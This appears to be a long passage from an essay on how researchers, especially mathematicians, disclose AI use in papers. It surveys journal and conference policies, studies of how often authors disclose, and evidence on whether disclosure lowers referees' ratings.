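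The PLOS requirements are the most useful to a reader who wants to know where to check, because authors must say which parts the tools affected and how they validated the output. ACM's are the least useful, despite the demand for full disclosure. ACM's sample sentence begins "ChatGPT was utilized to generate sections of this Work" and goes on to list text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations. An author who copied it would disclose nearly every kind of use without showing where in the paper the tool was used. Many authors will have seen that policy, since Arati Mohapatra and Danish Pruthi found in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* that 21 of 65 leading computer science conferences quote it, link to it or mention it.

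Medical journals don't agree on where disclosures should go either. ICMJE separates disclosures of writing help from those of data analysis, but the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, decided in August 2026 to put its mandatory disclosure in the acknowledgments, according to RheumNow. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance* (2026) describes the network's table of acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI.

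Oxford University Press chose a looser standard for what to disclose. It had surveyed more than 2,600 researchers, and 74% of them were unclear about which uses to disclose. Heaton (2026) announced the new guidelines in September in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*. Under these guidelines, authors should be open about "any significant use" of AI tools. They don't have to report trivial uses, but those who were already unsure what to disclose may now be unsure which uses count as significant.

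Weaver and colleagues propose that authors disclose AI use if another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about it to understand how the research was done or to judge whether it is reliable. They exempt spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting. They don't exempt decisions that experts would normally make but authors left to a model, even if a person verified them afterwards, and several minor uses can together be worth reporting. Under this test, authors must disclose a model's proof of a lemma even if they have checked every line.

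The draft is part of an effort by the World Conference on Research Integrity, with support from publishers' associations, COPE and the International Science Council. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), a guest post by the drafting team, says that researchers and publishers are struggling with inconsistent norms. The team planned three rounds of consultation in 2026, and SARUA's *Searching for a common global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* says the final text is due in early 2027.

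For an ordinary mathematician, the clearest conflict is over language editing, which the London Mathematical Society wants authors to declare and the draft standard lets them leave out. The exemption makes sense for grammar, since knowing about a corrected article or preposition wouldn't help a reader judge a proof. Translation is riskier because it can change what a claim means, and the draft gives it a category of its own. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosing language help can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, which may prejudice a referee, so they suggest hiding such disclosures during review.

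### Which uses readers want to know about

Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey of 109 computer science researchers provides the most detailed evidence on readers' expectations. Respondents rated 21 research tasks from 1 (authors need not disclose AI use) to 5 (authors should always disclose it). They rated each task three times, first with no mention of how much the human did, then with high human involvement, and then with low. High involvement meant that the author supplied most of the ideas and initiative and closely checked the output, while low involvement meant that the AI supplied most of them and the author checked loosely.

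The average rating was 2.95, close to "sometimes needed". Only generating synthetic data (4.02), developing theoretical models or frameworks, and proposing new hypotheses (3.54) were rated closest to "usually needed". The lowest-rated tasks were suggesting a title or keywords, suggesting a structure, formatting references, finding relevant literature (2.46) and editing for readability. Creating or editing code scored 2.96, although ACM's guidelines stress it. Low human involvement raised ratings by about half a point, and high involvement lowered them by slightly less.

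So respondents cared about both what the AI did and how closely someone supervised it, but most current rules cover only what it did. Respondents' ratings for the same task also varied widely. The sample was self-selected, and 70 of the 109 respondents had at most three years of research experience. Only 12 worked in theoretical computer science, the field closest to mathematics.

Mohapatra and Pruthi turned the ratings into a template. Under it, authors must disclose AI use for tasks rated 3.5 or more, should disclose it for tasks rated between 2.5 and 3.5, and may disclose it for tasks rated lower. They list the mandatory tasks they used AI for, those they did themselves, and those that don't apply to the paper. Then they add the recommended tasks, say how they reviewed the output, and accept responsibility.

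Proving a theorem is not among the template's 21 tasks or the 18 categories in the draft by Weaver and colleagues, although the draft allows fields to add their own. A mathematician using either list as written could report a spelling correction or a literature search but would have no category for a model's proof. Mohapatra and Pruthi encourage conferences and journals to repeat their survey, and a mathematical society could do so with proof tasks included.

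Some authors have already filled the gap. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) follows the template closely, but its authors also rule out using AI to formulate mathematical claims and mark proofs as not applicable. The best part of their statement is the account they added of their checks. They wrote the critical software themselves, confirmed that every cited paper was relevant, and recomputed every reported number from the recorded outputs except the costs, which they marked as estimates.

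A template also makes it easy to write a complete statement without thinking. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical statement in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026. It had every detail their respondents expected, including an acceptance of responsibility, but it probably did not describe all 95 projects accurately.

### The parts of a statement

Most rules require the model's name, but fewer than half of the survey's respondents wanted it. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), the mathematician Guo recommends describing what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising a product. In September 2026 Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University sent emails about 152 new mathematics papers on arXiv, asking each paper's authors to add a statement on AI or improve the one they had. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that some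 explicitly refused to name their model, and one pointed him to a long footnote in another paper. *Relational Composition as Parallel Transport* also names no product, only "generative AI tools (large language models)", and gives no reason.

Guo is right that a reader checking a lemma needs to know that a model proved it more than which company sold the model. But anyone who wants to learn what models can do needs the version, since "ChatGPT" has referred to many different models since 2022. Authors may as well name the version, which takes only a few words. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on liability and keeping people able to take over from machines, gives the product, Claude Code, and the months of its use. Dates help when a company changes a product without changing its name.

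A disclosure statement should be most precise about the model's task. De Bie asks authors to identify the section, theorem or lemma and to say whether they used the model to explore, prove or review. He warns that "proofreading" is ambiguous, since it can mean checking the spelling or the mathematics. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, the MIT mathematician Etingof (2026) likewise tells students to name the models and state each one's exact role.

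Authors who study AI have to separate the models they studied from those that helped them. In *From Sorry to QED* (2026), Claude and Gemini polished the wording and checked notation and references, while ChatGPT generated proof sketches inside the system the paper presents. Its authors call ChatGPT's role "part of the method" and point to the sections that describe it. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how models write about obligation, also separates the AI text it analyses from the AI help its authors had with code, figures and drafting.

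Weaver and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place a disclosure. A separate statement is easy to find and compare across papers, but it removes the information from its context and may encourage authors to comply without explaining much. Notes spread through the paper stay next to the work they describe, but readers can miss them. Mathematicians can easily do both, because numbered lemmas give them an exact place for a note. A reader who opens a paper at Lemma 3 will probably never see the acknowledgments, so a short remark under the lemma is useful even if it repeats what they say.

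Disclosure statements are usually vaguest about how the work was checked. "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work" could mean a week of careful checking or one quick read. Weaver and colleagues contrast a generic sentence like this with a descriptive one, in which named authors re-run the analyses against raw data or compare each citation with the original publication. *The Institutional Window* says that its author checked every reference against the publisher's record and regenerated every number from the deposited code instead of copying it. A mathematics paper could similarly say "two of us checked every step without looking at each other's notes," which a referee can weigh. Authors should also say what they could not check. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, for instance, explains that some results from other papers enter the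 Lean proofs as assumptions, so readers have to trust those papers.

In the survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to declare that they accept responsibility. Weaver and colleagues report the counterargument that authors already confirm their responsibility when they submit, so a public declaration may become a formality. The declaration takes little effort and does no harm, but readers learn more from an account of how the authors checked the work. Etingof gives a reason for including it when he tells students that full responsibility comes with the full credit they get for results AI helped them prove.

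Finally, authors can say what they did not use AI for. Survey respondents considered this the least necessary detail, and a long list of unused tools is tedious. But according to Weaver and colleagues, silence can mean that the authors used no AI, used it in ways they thought minor, hid their use, or never considered the question. De Bie therefore asks authors who used no AI to say so. Weaver and colleagues are consulting on whether to require this, as journals already do for conflicts of interest, though they worry that a requirement would single AI out and burden everybody with another declaration.

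When researchers use AI for some of a paper, saying where they did not use it helps most for the part that readers would otherwise wonder about. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, discloses that AI was used for much of its code, grading and text. It also states that the hypotheses and the design were the authors' own and that "generative AI tools did not propose or refine them."

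De Bie adds that authors should always disclose money or priority access from AI companies, a conflict of interest that the survey and most rules on AI use leave out. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician affiliated with Lille University, thinks every mathematics paper should have a "resources disclosure". In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), she discloses that a basic language model corrected her English, and then that she has a temporary position, lives on a competitive scholarship, and has no access to a professional AI account. Such disclosures would help readers compare a theorem from someone with unlimited use of the best model with one from someone who had neither money nor time, although many authors may not want to publish details of their employment.

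### Rewriting "We used ChatGPT"

Consider again the two mathematicians who prove how many colours a certain kind of map needs. Suppose that a model proved one of their lemmas, found references and edited their introduction. With some invented details, "We used ChatGPT" could become:

> We used ChatGPT (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) for three tasks. It found the proof of Lemma 3.2. We gave it the statement and our own failed attempt, and its fourth answer was correct except for a missing case, which we supplied. We rewrote the proof, and each of us checked every step. We searched MathSciNet for earlier proofs of the lemma and found none. ChatGPT also suggested 14 related papers, six of which we read and cite, and corrected the English in the introduction. We did not use AI for the other proofs, the choice of problem or the rest of the text. We take responsibility for the whole paper.

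The sentence about finding the proof gives credit for it. The details about the missing case and the double check help a referee judge how much care Lemma 3.2 still needs. The search in MathSciNet, a database of the mathematical literature, matters because a model can reproduce a published argument without citing its source. The mentions of the fourth answer and the failed attempt describe a small part of the method. The authors could also add a note under the lemma, "ChatGPT found this proof (see the statement on AI use)."

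If only one author had checked the proof, the statement should say so. If neither had understood the last case, the paper shouldn't present the lemma as proved. The authors could drop the sentence about English under the draft standard, but not in a journal of the London Mathematical Society. A medical journal that follows ICMJE would also ask for the description in the cover letter.

Mohapatra and Pruthi's template would produce a worse statement here. It makes disclosure optional for finding literature and editing for readability, and it has no entry for the lemma, so the authors could follow it exactly and still leave out the only use that matters much.

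### Huiberts's objection

Even this longer statement would not satisfy Huiberts, who argues in her essay of November 2026 that disclosure is not methodology. She thinks that a paper whose authors worked partly as "machine operators" needs a proper methods section, easily a page long. Among other things, she would like authors to report:

- how many times they gave the problem to each model, and how often the key ideas came back
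- what subscription they used, for how many days, and what the work would have cost at list prices
- what they put in the prompts, including strategies and papers they suggested along the way
- where the model claimed the ideas came from, and whether that was true
- which important steps the model left out, and which details it added needlessly
- the complete transcripts

As an example of what goes missing, Huiberts describes popso, an optimisation program that Marcin Polkowski built with AI. Polkowski announced it by asking how long it takes to write a competitive program of this kind, and answered with a joke. One of Huiberts's several complaints is that Polkowski could have answered the question seriously and didn't.

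She also criticises STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For 2027 it requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI and offers a template headed "AI methodology". Authors name the tool, briefly describe how they used it, list the sections it materially affected, and confirm that they verified everything. The completed template is a decent warning, since it directs readers to particular sections, but Huiberts is right that it hardly describes a method.

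Her strongest argument is that some of this information is soon lost. Only the people who ran the model know what they typed and how often it failed. Once the paper is public, nobody can repeat the experiment cleanly, because later models may have learned the proof from it.

One objection is that long statements burden authors. In Oxford University Press's survey, only 36% of researchers kept records of their AI use, and the group that had gained most from AI was the most worried about the administrative work of disclosing it. Some of the people Weaver and colleagues consulted thought even a description of the checking was excessive. The objection is persuasive for the first item on Huiberts's list, because two mathematicians who got their lemma on the fourth attempt have no reason to run three models a hundred times each, and few researchers have the budget. It is weaker for the transcripts,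 which already exist and can go in an online repository after the authors remove anything private.

The other reply is that a long statement adds little when anyone can check the proof. Guo wants referees to judge correctness by the same standard with or without AI. This removes much of the need for a warning, especially when Lean has checked the argument. It does not answer Huiberts, who isn't asking whether the theorem is true. She compares models to telescopes because astronomers cannot learn about planets without studying their instruments. The comparison only partly holds, since readers can check a proof without the model that produced it. But without a methods section, mathematicians lose knowledge about the models, including how much help the models needed.

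Guo wants evaluators to give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce. Evaluators can hardly estimate which parts those are unless authors report which hints a model needed and which problems it failed to solve.

A journal could therefore reasonably publish a theorem without a methods section while encouraging authors to write one, and could ask for more detail as the model's share of the work grows. For one lemma, a paragraph like the example above is enough. When agents found all the proofs and wrote the text, how they did it may interest readers as much as the theorem. Huiberts praises the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams for giving this kind of account after recent work on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, though she wishes they had included it in the paper.

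## How many authors disclose AI use, and why others do not

Many authors don't include an AI disclosure statement in their papers. A paper without one looks the same whether its authors avoided AI or let a model prove the main theorem. Counting statements is easy, but estimating how much AI use goes undisclosed takes a good deal of inference.

### A week of mathematics papers

The clearest figures for mathematics come from De Bie, who read the statements in the 152 arXiv papers whose authors he emailed. These were all the new papers from 14 to 18 September 2026 in the two categories he follows for his research, classical analysis and representation theory.

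| What the authors stated | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No use of AI | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI for language, typesetting or figures only | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |

The two fields gave almost the same result, so the totals probably don't reflect the habits of one small community. The week was unusual, though, because OpenAI had just announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and some authors may have thought harder than they normally would about how to describe their use of AI.

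De Bie believes that the 53 papers understate the use of AI for mathematics. He is very likely right, because authors have several reasons to leave out AI help and little reason to invent it. The true share would be 35% if none of the 85 papers without a statement involved such help, and 91% if all of them did. The statements can't narrow this range much. Of the 67 papers that had one, 53 reported mathematical use, but authors who relied heavily on AI had more to report, and those who used none often see no point in a statement. De Bie found that they sometimes needed convincing to include one.

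By mid-October he had 33 replies, all pleasant, though AI had written some of them. Several authors promised to add a statement about AI use when they revised their papers, so at least some had left it out from habit and not to hide anything. One author said that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Another compared the influence of AI to what happened to the Italian school of algebraic geometry, an early twentieth-century group whose intuitive arguments later mathematicians had to repair. An arXiv editor promised to look further into AI statements. Most authors didn't reply, and those who had deliberately kept quiet about using AI had the least reason to reply.

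### Statements at two computer science conferences

Mohapatra and Pruthi examined far more papers. They surveyed researchers and also collected 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025 (a leading conference on language processing). They used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the statements and label their contents. On samples that people had also labelled, it found every statement and scored about 91% for identifying the tasks disclosed.

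Of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR, 64% had a statement on AI use, compared with 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP. This difference is weak evidence that one group was more honest than the other, because ICLR encouraged a separate section in the paper, while EMNLP let authors disclose in a submission checklist. The ICLR figure also includes rejected and withdrawn papers.

Editing is the most commonly disclosed use, mentioned in 96.5% of statements at ICLR and 81.4% at EMNLP. Code is next, at 16.1% and 23.3%. Only about 2% at either conference mention generating synthetic data, the task for which survey respondents most wanted disclosure. Perhaps few authors use AI for that. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspect that people regard polishing text and editing code as more acceptable, so authors both do these things more often and admit to them more readily. An audit of statements can't show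 whether authors rarely use AI to generate synthetic data or rarely disclose it.

Most of the statements also don't accept responsibility for the work, which is what readers most want from authors. In the survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to do so, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements did. Almost half of the ICLR statements instead listed things the authors had not used AI for, so many authors evidently wanted to protect their claim to the ideas.

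In an extreme case, 95 ICLR submissions contained the same disclosure statement. According to the statement, the model was used only for rephrasing, grammar and flow, and had no part in the ideas or analysis. Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that the papers shared authors, but they did not. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified the statement itself as AI-generated.

ICLR made the section mandatory a year later, and the statements changed. Most of the 2027 statements that Leysen and colleagues sorted reported using AI for more than help with the text and chores. Some of the change must come from better models, since agents could do much more research in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. The requirement probably helped too, because authors could no longer say nothing. The comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

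### Estimating what authors leave out

Researchers have to infer undisclosed AI use from the text, for example by running an AI-text detector on each paper. *Prevalence of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Text in Neurosurgical Publications* (Schneider, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) applied two tests to 100 neurosurgery papers from 2023 and 2024. It counted a paper only if a classifier labeled the text as AI-generated and the text's perplexity was below 100. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, so predictable wording scores low. Models tend to write predictably, but so do people who write in a set format, as surgeons often must. Requiring both results reduces false alarms but misses more AI-generated text.

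Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles published in JAMA Network Open, a general medical journal, between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged an article if it gave a probability above 50% that a model had written more than 10% of the text. It flagged 195 articles (2.7%), and the monthly share rose from zero to 11.3% over the period. The journal requires authors to disclose AI use, but only six of the flagged articles (3.1%) included a disclosure of AI help with writing.

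Before chatbots were popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of the articles in a month, most likely in error. If it wrongly flagged 1% of articles throughout, about 70 of the 195 flags would be wrong. It also flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors said they had used a model for writing. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to pass the 10% threshold, or the detector may have missed it. Wolfrath and colleagues may also have undercounted disclosures, because they searched the acknowledgments for product names such as ChatGPT and Claude and would have overlooked an author who thanked "an AI tool".

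The other method estimates how much of the text in a large group of papers is AI-written, without classifying individual papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "meticulous" occurs in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by a model. If it occurs in 3% of this year's abstracts, that would fit a mixture of 80% human and 20% model writing. The real calculation uses many words and finds the mixture that makes the observed text most probable.

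In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) used this method on more than 5.2 million papers from 5,114 journals. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of those policies allowed its use if authors disclosed it. AI text grew just as fast in these journals as in journals without a policy. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 whose authors disclosed help with writing, about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but they estimate that about 40 papers still showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

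The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough, because it compares an estimated proportion of AI content with a proportion of papers. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but many journals ask for them in a separate section before the references, so they may have missed some. Word frequencies can also mislead, because writing is often formulaic in some technical fields and among people using a second language. Most importantly, the method can't distinguish a paragraph that AI corrected from one it invented, and some journals don't ask authors to disclose corrections. But even if three-quarters of the estimated AI use were false alarms or exempt editing, there would still be ten undisclosed papers for each disclosed one.

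Steady growth in AI use doesn't mean that journal policies failed, since most of them ask for disclosure and don't try to reduce use. A better test is whether authors in journals with a policy disclose more often. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use came from such journals. About 70% of journals have a policy, so that is about what one would expect if the policies had no effect. This is weak evidence either way, because there are so few papers and some policies are quite new.

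Studies of single specialties give very different figures. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* cites a study by Sweeney and colleagues that reported AI-generated content in 89.8% of 196 articles from ten leading orthopaedic journals. All ten journals require authors to disclose AI use, but only 1.0% of the articles included a disclosure. Orthopaedic surgeons are unlikely to use AI several times as often as everyone else in medicine, so the gap between 89.8% and the 11.3% in *JAMA Network Open* is probably due more to the detector and its threshold than to a difference in use. *Lexical Diffusion* found that 28 of 633 research articles (4.4%) in the journal *Ophthalmology Science* disclosed AI help with writing between January 2024 and May 2026, but it warns that it can't show how many authors used AI without reporting it.

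Surveys can also measure undisclosed AI use. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers by the journal *Nature*. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they hadn't but would be willing to. These answers don't depend on an AI detector, and people are more likely to hide such behaviour than to invent it.

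Even so, disclosure is becoming more common. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that a Web of Science search found 1,221 papers with a visible disclosure in August 2024, and the same search found 4,647 a year later. AI use has also been growing quickly, so the rise doesn't mean the gap between use and disclosure is closing.

### Why authors stay silent

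Some authors don't know what they are supposed to report, and this can lead them to hide their AI use. In the Oxford University Press survey that Heaton announced, one respondent wrote, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable", and gave uncertainty about what to disclose as the reason.

The wording of the rules adds to the confusion. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals want authors to disclose AI that helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not AI that checked its grammar. A chatbot asked to fix a clumsy paragraph corrects the grammar and edits the text at the same time. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, criticises forms that offer only yes or no, because an author who used AI to correct a few commas must tick the same box as one who used it to interpret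 the data.

Other authors understand the rule but fear the consequences of disclosing. In the Oxford survey, 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others see their work. Matsubara describes a dilemma for authors in medicine. A journal might give a lower score to a polished manuscript with an AI disclosure, but it might also wonder why authors who reported important data in awkward English had not used AI.

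In mathematics, the fear of disclosing AI use is mostly about credit. The mathematician Brett Wick discusses it in *The Disclosure Tax*, from Washington University in St. Louis. Colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it to others hesitate to mention it in their papers. They expect readers to take "AI helped with the execution" to mean "AI had the ideas". They don't expect referees to think the proof is wrong, since referees can check it. Wick thinks this worry is especially common in pure mathematics because its culture treats ideas as personal property. This worry is close to the shame that Max Lieblich objects to.

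Authors who write in a second language have a further reason not to disclose, because disclosing help with their English can reveal that it isn't their first language, as the first sentence of Alice Barbora Tumpach's statement on Proofs and Prompts does. Not disclosing doesn't necessarily protect them. In an experiment on scientific abstracts, one participant took a human-written text for the work of a non-native speaker and then decided that a model had probably written it. Non-native speakers therefore risk suspicion whether or not they use a model, and they probably benefit most from using one. He and Bu found that AI text grew faster in papers from non-English-speaking countries than in papers from English-speaking ones.

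Some researchers have reasons other than fear for not disclosing AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which some said they had judged their own use appropriate or that everyone now uses these tools.

### How readers rate work that discloses AI

Whether the fear is justified depends on how readers react to a disclosure. Outside science, they usually rate the work lower. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in the people and organisations who disclosed it, though less among readers with a favourable view of AI. According to Leysen and colleagues' summary of other experiments, the penalty grows with the AI's share of the work, so it is larger for AI-generated writing than for AI-edited writing.

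Akpinar and colleagues' experiment gave a more encouraging result. They recruited 69 people with training in machine learning and showed them abstracts of papers from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT. Each paper had three abstracts: the original, one edited by a small model, and one the model generated from the paper's full text. One group knew which kind they were reading. The other group had to guess, and 35 of its 98 guesses were right, no better than chance. Participants then rated the abstracts on statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy", from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

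| Abstract | Trust, readers guessing | Trust, readers told | Clarity, readers guessing | Clarity, readers told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Generated by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Readers who knew that a model had edited an abstract trusted it about half a point more than readers who had to guess. When they saw all three versions together, they also chose the edited one most often. Akpinar and colleagues report that trust rose even for abstracts that the model had generated, but the estimate barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.54, although it became statistically distinguishable from zero.

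The experiment supports disclosing AI editing more than it supports disclosure in general. Unlike real reviewers, the guessing group had instructions to look for AI, and they suspected it in all three kinds of abstract. A referee who reads a paper without a disclosure statement may never wonder whether AI was used. The experiment had no such unsuspecting readers, so it lacks the comparison that matters to an author who is thinking of not disclosing.

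*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) tested the effect of telling people who revise an AI-written text that AI wrote it. Participants who knew this were slightly less confident in the abstract at first. Once the abstracts were edited, reviewers accepted 77.3% of theirs, compared with 70.6% of those from participants who didn't know. The difference may be due to chance (p = 0.081), but an effect is plausible, since participants who put more effort into editing had better chances of acceptance. If the effect is real, it is a reason for co-authors to tell each other when they use AI.

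Evidence from actual refereeing is scarce. In one study that Leysen and colleagues cite, human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when a detector found AI text in them, while strong papers were unaffected. Disclosure statements may have a different effect from AI text itself, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether a statement alone changes a human referee's rating.

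They ran that test on AI reviewers instead. They took 150 real ICLR 2027 submissions and replaced only the text of the AI-use section, with up to nine versions per paper. The disclosed use ranged from none, through help with writing, code and research, to experiments planned and run by an agent and, finally, a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers from three companies then rated the papers from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews for about $1,380.

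Statements that AI had helped made no detectable difference to the ratings. They differed from those for "no AI" by between −0.07 and +0.13 points, and the data make an average loss of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Three of the six reviewers gave lower ratings when told that an agent had run the experiments. Google's Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points when asked only for a rating and 0.32 when it wrote a review first, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 took off 0.19 and 0.13 in the same two conditions. All six reviewers gave lower ratings when told that AI had written the entire paper, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

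A half-point penalty is enough to affect which papers are accepted. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, as ICLR did in 2026, and had one accepted paper at a time disclose the use of an agent. Because of the disclosure, reviewers with a significant penalty rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of these papers than they would have in a second review without it.

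For an author who used a model to prove a lemma, the finding about help is reassuring, but the evidence for it is limited. To save money, Leysen and colleagues didn't show Sonnet or Argon the statements about code and research help, although those two were among the reviewers that penalised agents. They also used only one wording for each level. The wording for the AI-written paper was the only disclosure of AI use without a statement that the authors took responsibility, which may explain some of its large penalty.

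### Wick's disclosure tax

Wick calls the penalty for disclosing AI use a tax, and argues that it falls mostly on those who disclose early. Nobody currently rewards a paper for candour, and a sceptical referee might punish it, so each author sensibly waits for others to go first. If everybody disclosed, a statement about AI would be as routine as a software citation and would do authors almost no harm. For now, almost nobody discloses using AI tools, although nearly everyone does use them, and Wick fears that the rules will eventually be written in response to a scandal.

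Invented numbers can illustrate when this reasoning works. Suppose that disclosure lowers a paper's review score by 0.5 points when few authors disclose and by 0.05 when most do, and that an author whose concealment is discovered loses 2 points. If the chance of detection is *p*, an author who stays silent loses 2*p* points on average, so disclosing is better when 2*p* is larger than the loss from disclosure. That requires a chance of detection above 25% (0.5 ÷ 2) when few others disclose, but only above 2.5% (0.05 ÷ 2) when most do.

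| Chance of detection | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice when few disclose | Cheaper choice when most disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | Silence | Silence |
| 10% | 0.20 | Silence | Disclosure |
| 30% | 0.60 | Disclosure | Disclosure |

If the chance of detection is 10%, Wick is right that authors have a coordination problem. Each author does best by doing what most others do, so universal silence and universal disclosure are both stable, and a field can stay stuck in the worse one even though nobody prefers it. If the disadvantage of disclosing shrinks steadily as more authors disclose, then once two-thirds of them do, the rest do better by disclosing too, without anyone having to punish them.

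If the chance of detection is 1%, coordination can't sustain universal disclosure, because an author would be 0.03 points better off staying silent even if everyone else disclosed. Journals would then have to raise the chance of detection, raise the penalty, or reduce the disadvantage of disclosing.

The little evidence available suggests that the chance is low, at least for a sizable penalty. Detectors miss a lot of AI text, and an editor who trusts one too much will accuse innocent people. Suspicion also has to lead to a penalty before it can deter anyone. If referees correctly suspected one undisclosed paper in five, and one such suspicion in twenty had consequences, the effective chance would be 1%. The penalty may also fall below 2 points, because exposure is hardly embarrassing in a field where nearly everyone uses AI quietly. If it fell to 0.5 points, silence would carry a lower expected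 penalty than disclosure unless detection were certain.

Disclosure may harm authors less than they fear. If human referees behave like the AI reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' experiment, a statement about editing or code does authors almost no harm, and even a small chance of detection makes disclosure worthwhile. Authors who stay silent about such help need reassurance and clearer rules more than enforcement. Wick recommends separating typesetting, literature search and routine checks, which are close to using software, from help with the strategy of a proof, which needs its own careful sentence. A general statement such as "we used AI" exposes authors who used it only for routine tasks to the distrust attached to help with strategy.

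The calculation also leaves out conscience. In 53 of De Bie's 152 papers, authors reported using AI for the mathematics, although most papers in their categories had no statement. If an author values honesty at 0.3 points, the loss from disclosing when few others do falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance of detection needed to make disclosure worthwhile falls from 25% to 10%. Such authors can start moving the share who disclose towards two-thirds, the point at which everyone else has a reason to join. Wick thinks they are doing the field a service.

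Wick's diagnosis fits ordinary AI help fairly well but heavy use badly. Researchers whose agents did most of the work face the largest penalty for saying so, and they will keep gaining from silence the longest as norms change. Readers also most want to know about these cases. In these cases, journals need a way to enforce disclosure as well as a shared habit of it.

### Whether journals should require it

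William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences must urgently require detailed disclosure of AI use rather than wait for it to become a habit. He says researchers should treat disclosure as part of the research, not as an extra chore. He starts from the premise that openness in scientific writing is always responsible, so when in doubt, authors should give more detail than readers strictly need.

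Kretschmer argues that mathematicians never had to make research ethics a central issue or a required part of their training, beyond basic questions of ownership and attribution. Proof protected their field from the replication failures that troubled psychology and medicine, and they don't experiment on people or animals. He thinks models that prove theorems may end this exemption. He says disclosure must be part of the solution, though he doesn't claim it will solve every problem. His own essay opens by listing what he used GPT-5.6 Sol for, including finding words he could define but not recall.

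Kretschmer's urgency comes from serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. SODA already required disclosure, but its rule was vague. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few of those who did disclose gave enough detail to be useful. He concludes that conferences need a stricter, more precise rule. A sceptic could instead conclude from the same experience that requirements mainly burden people who would have behaved well anyway.

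The data scientist Stephen Turner requires disclosure from his own students but feels awkward about it. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (Turner, 2026), he sets out the strongest case he can against disclosure rules. A detector can't reconstruct how somebody worked, such as whether an author asked a model for an argument and then wrote every sentence unaided. Dishonest authors can leave the disclosure box empty, so only honest ones have to explain themselves. Disclosure also makes referees suspicious, and it doesn't help anyone judge whether the conclusions follow from the results. Turner cites Harlan Krumholz, editor of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, who explained in an editorial that his journal doesn't require AI disclosures because authors are responsible for what they publish in any case. The use of AI to help conduct the research still belongs in the methods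 section.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) proposes a rule between the two. Publishers would require more detail when AI is used for data, statistics, modelling or code, and generally none when it edits, translates or drafts prose. This distinction is hard to apply to mathematics, because the prose of a proof is itself the analysis. A model that drafts the argument connecting two lemmas may supply a step that the authors never thought through.

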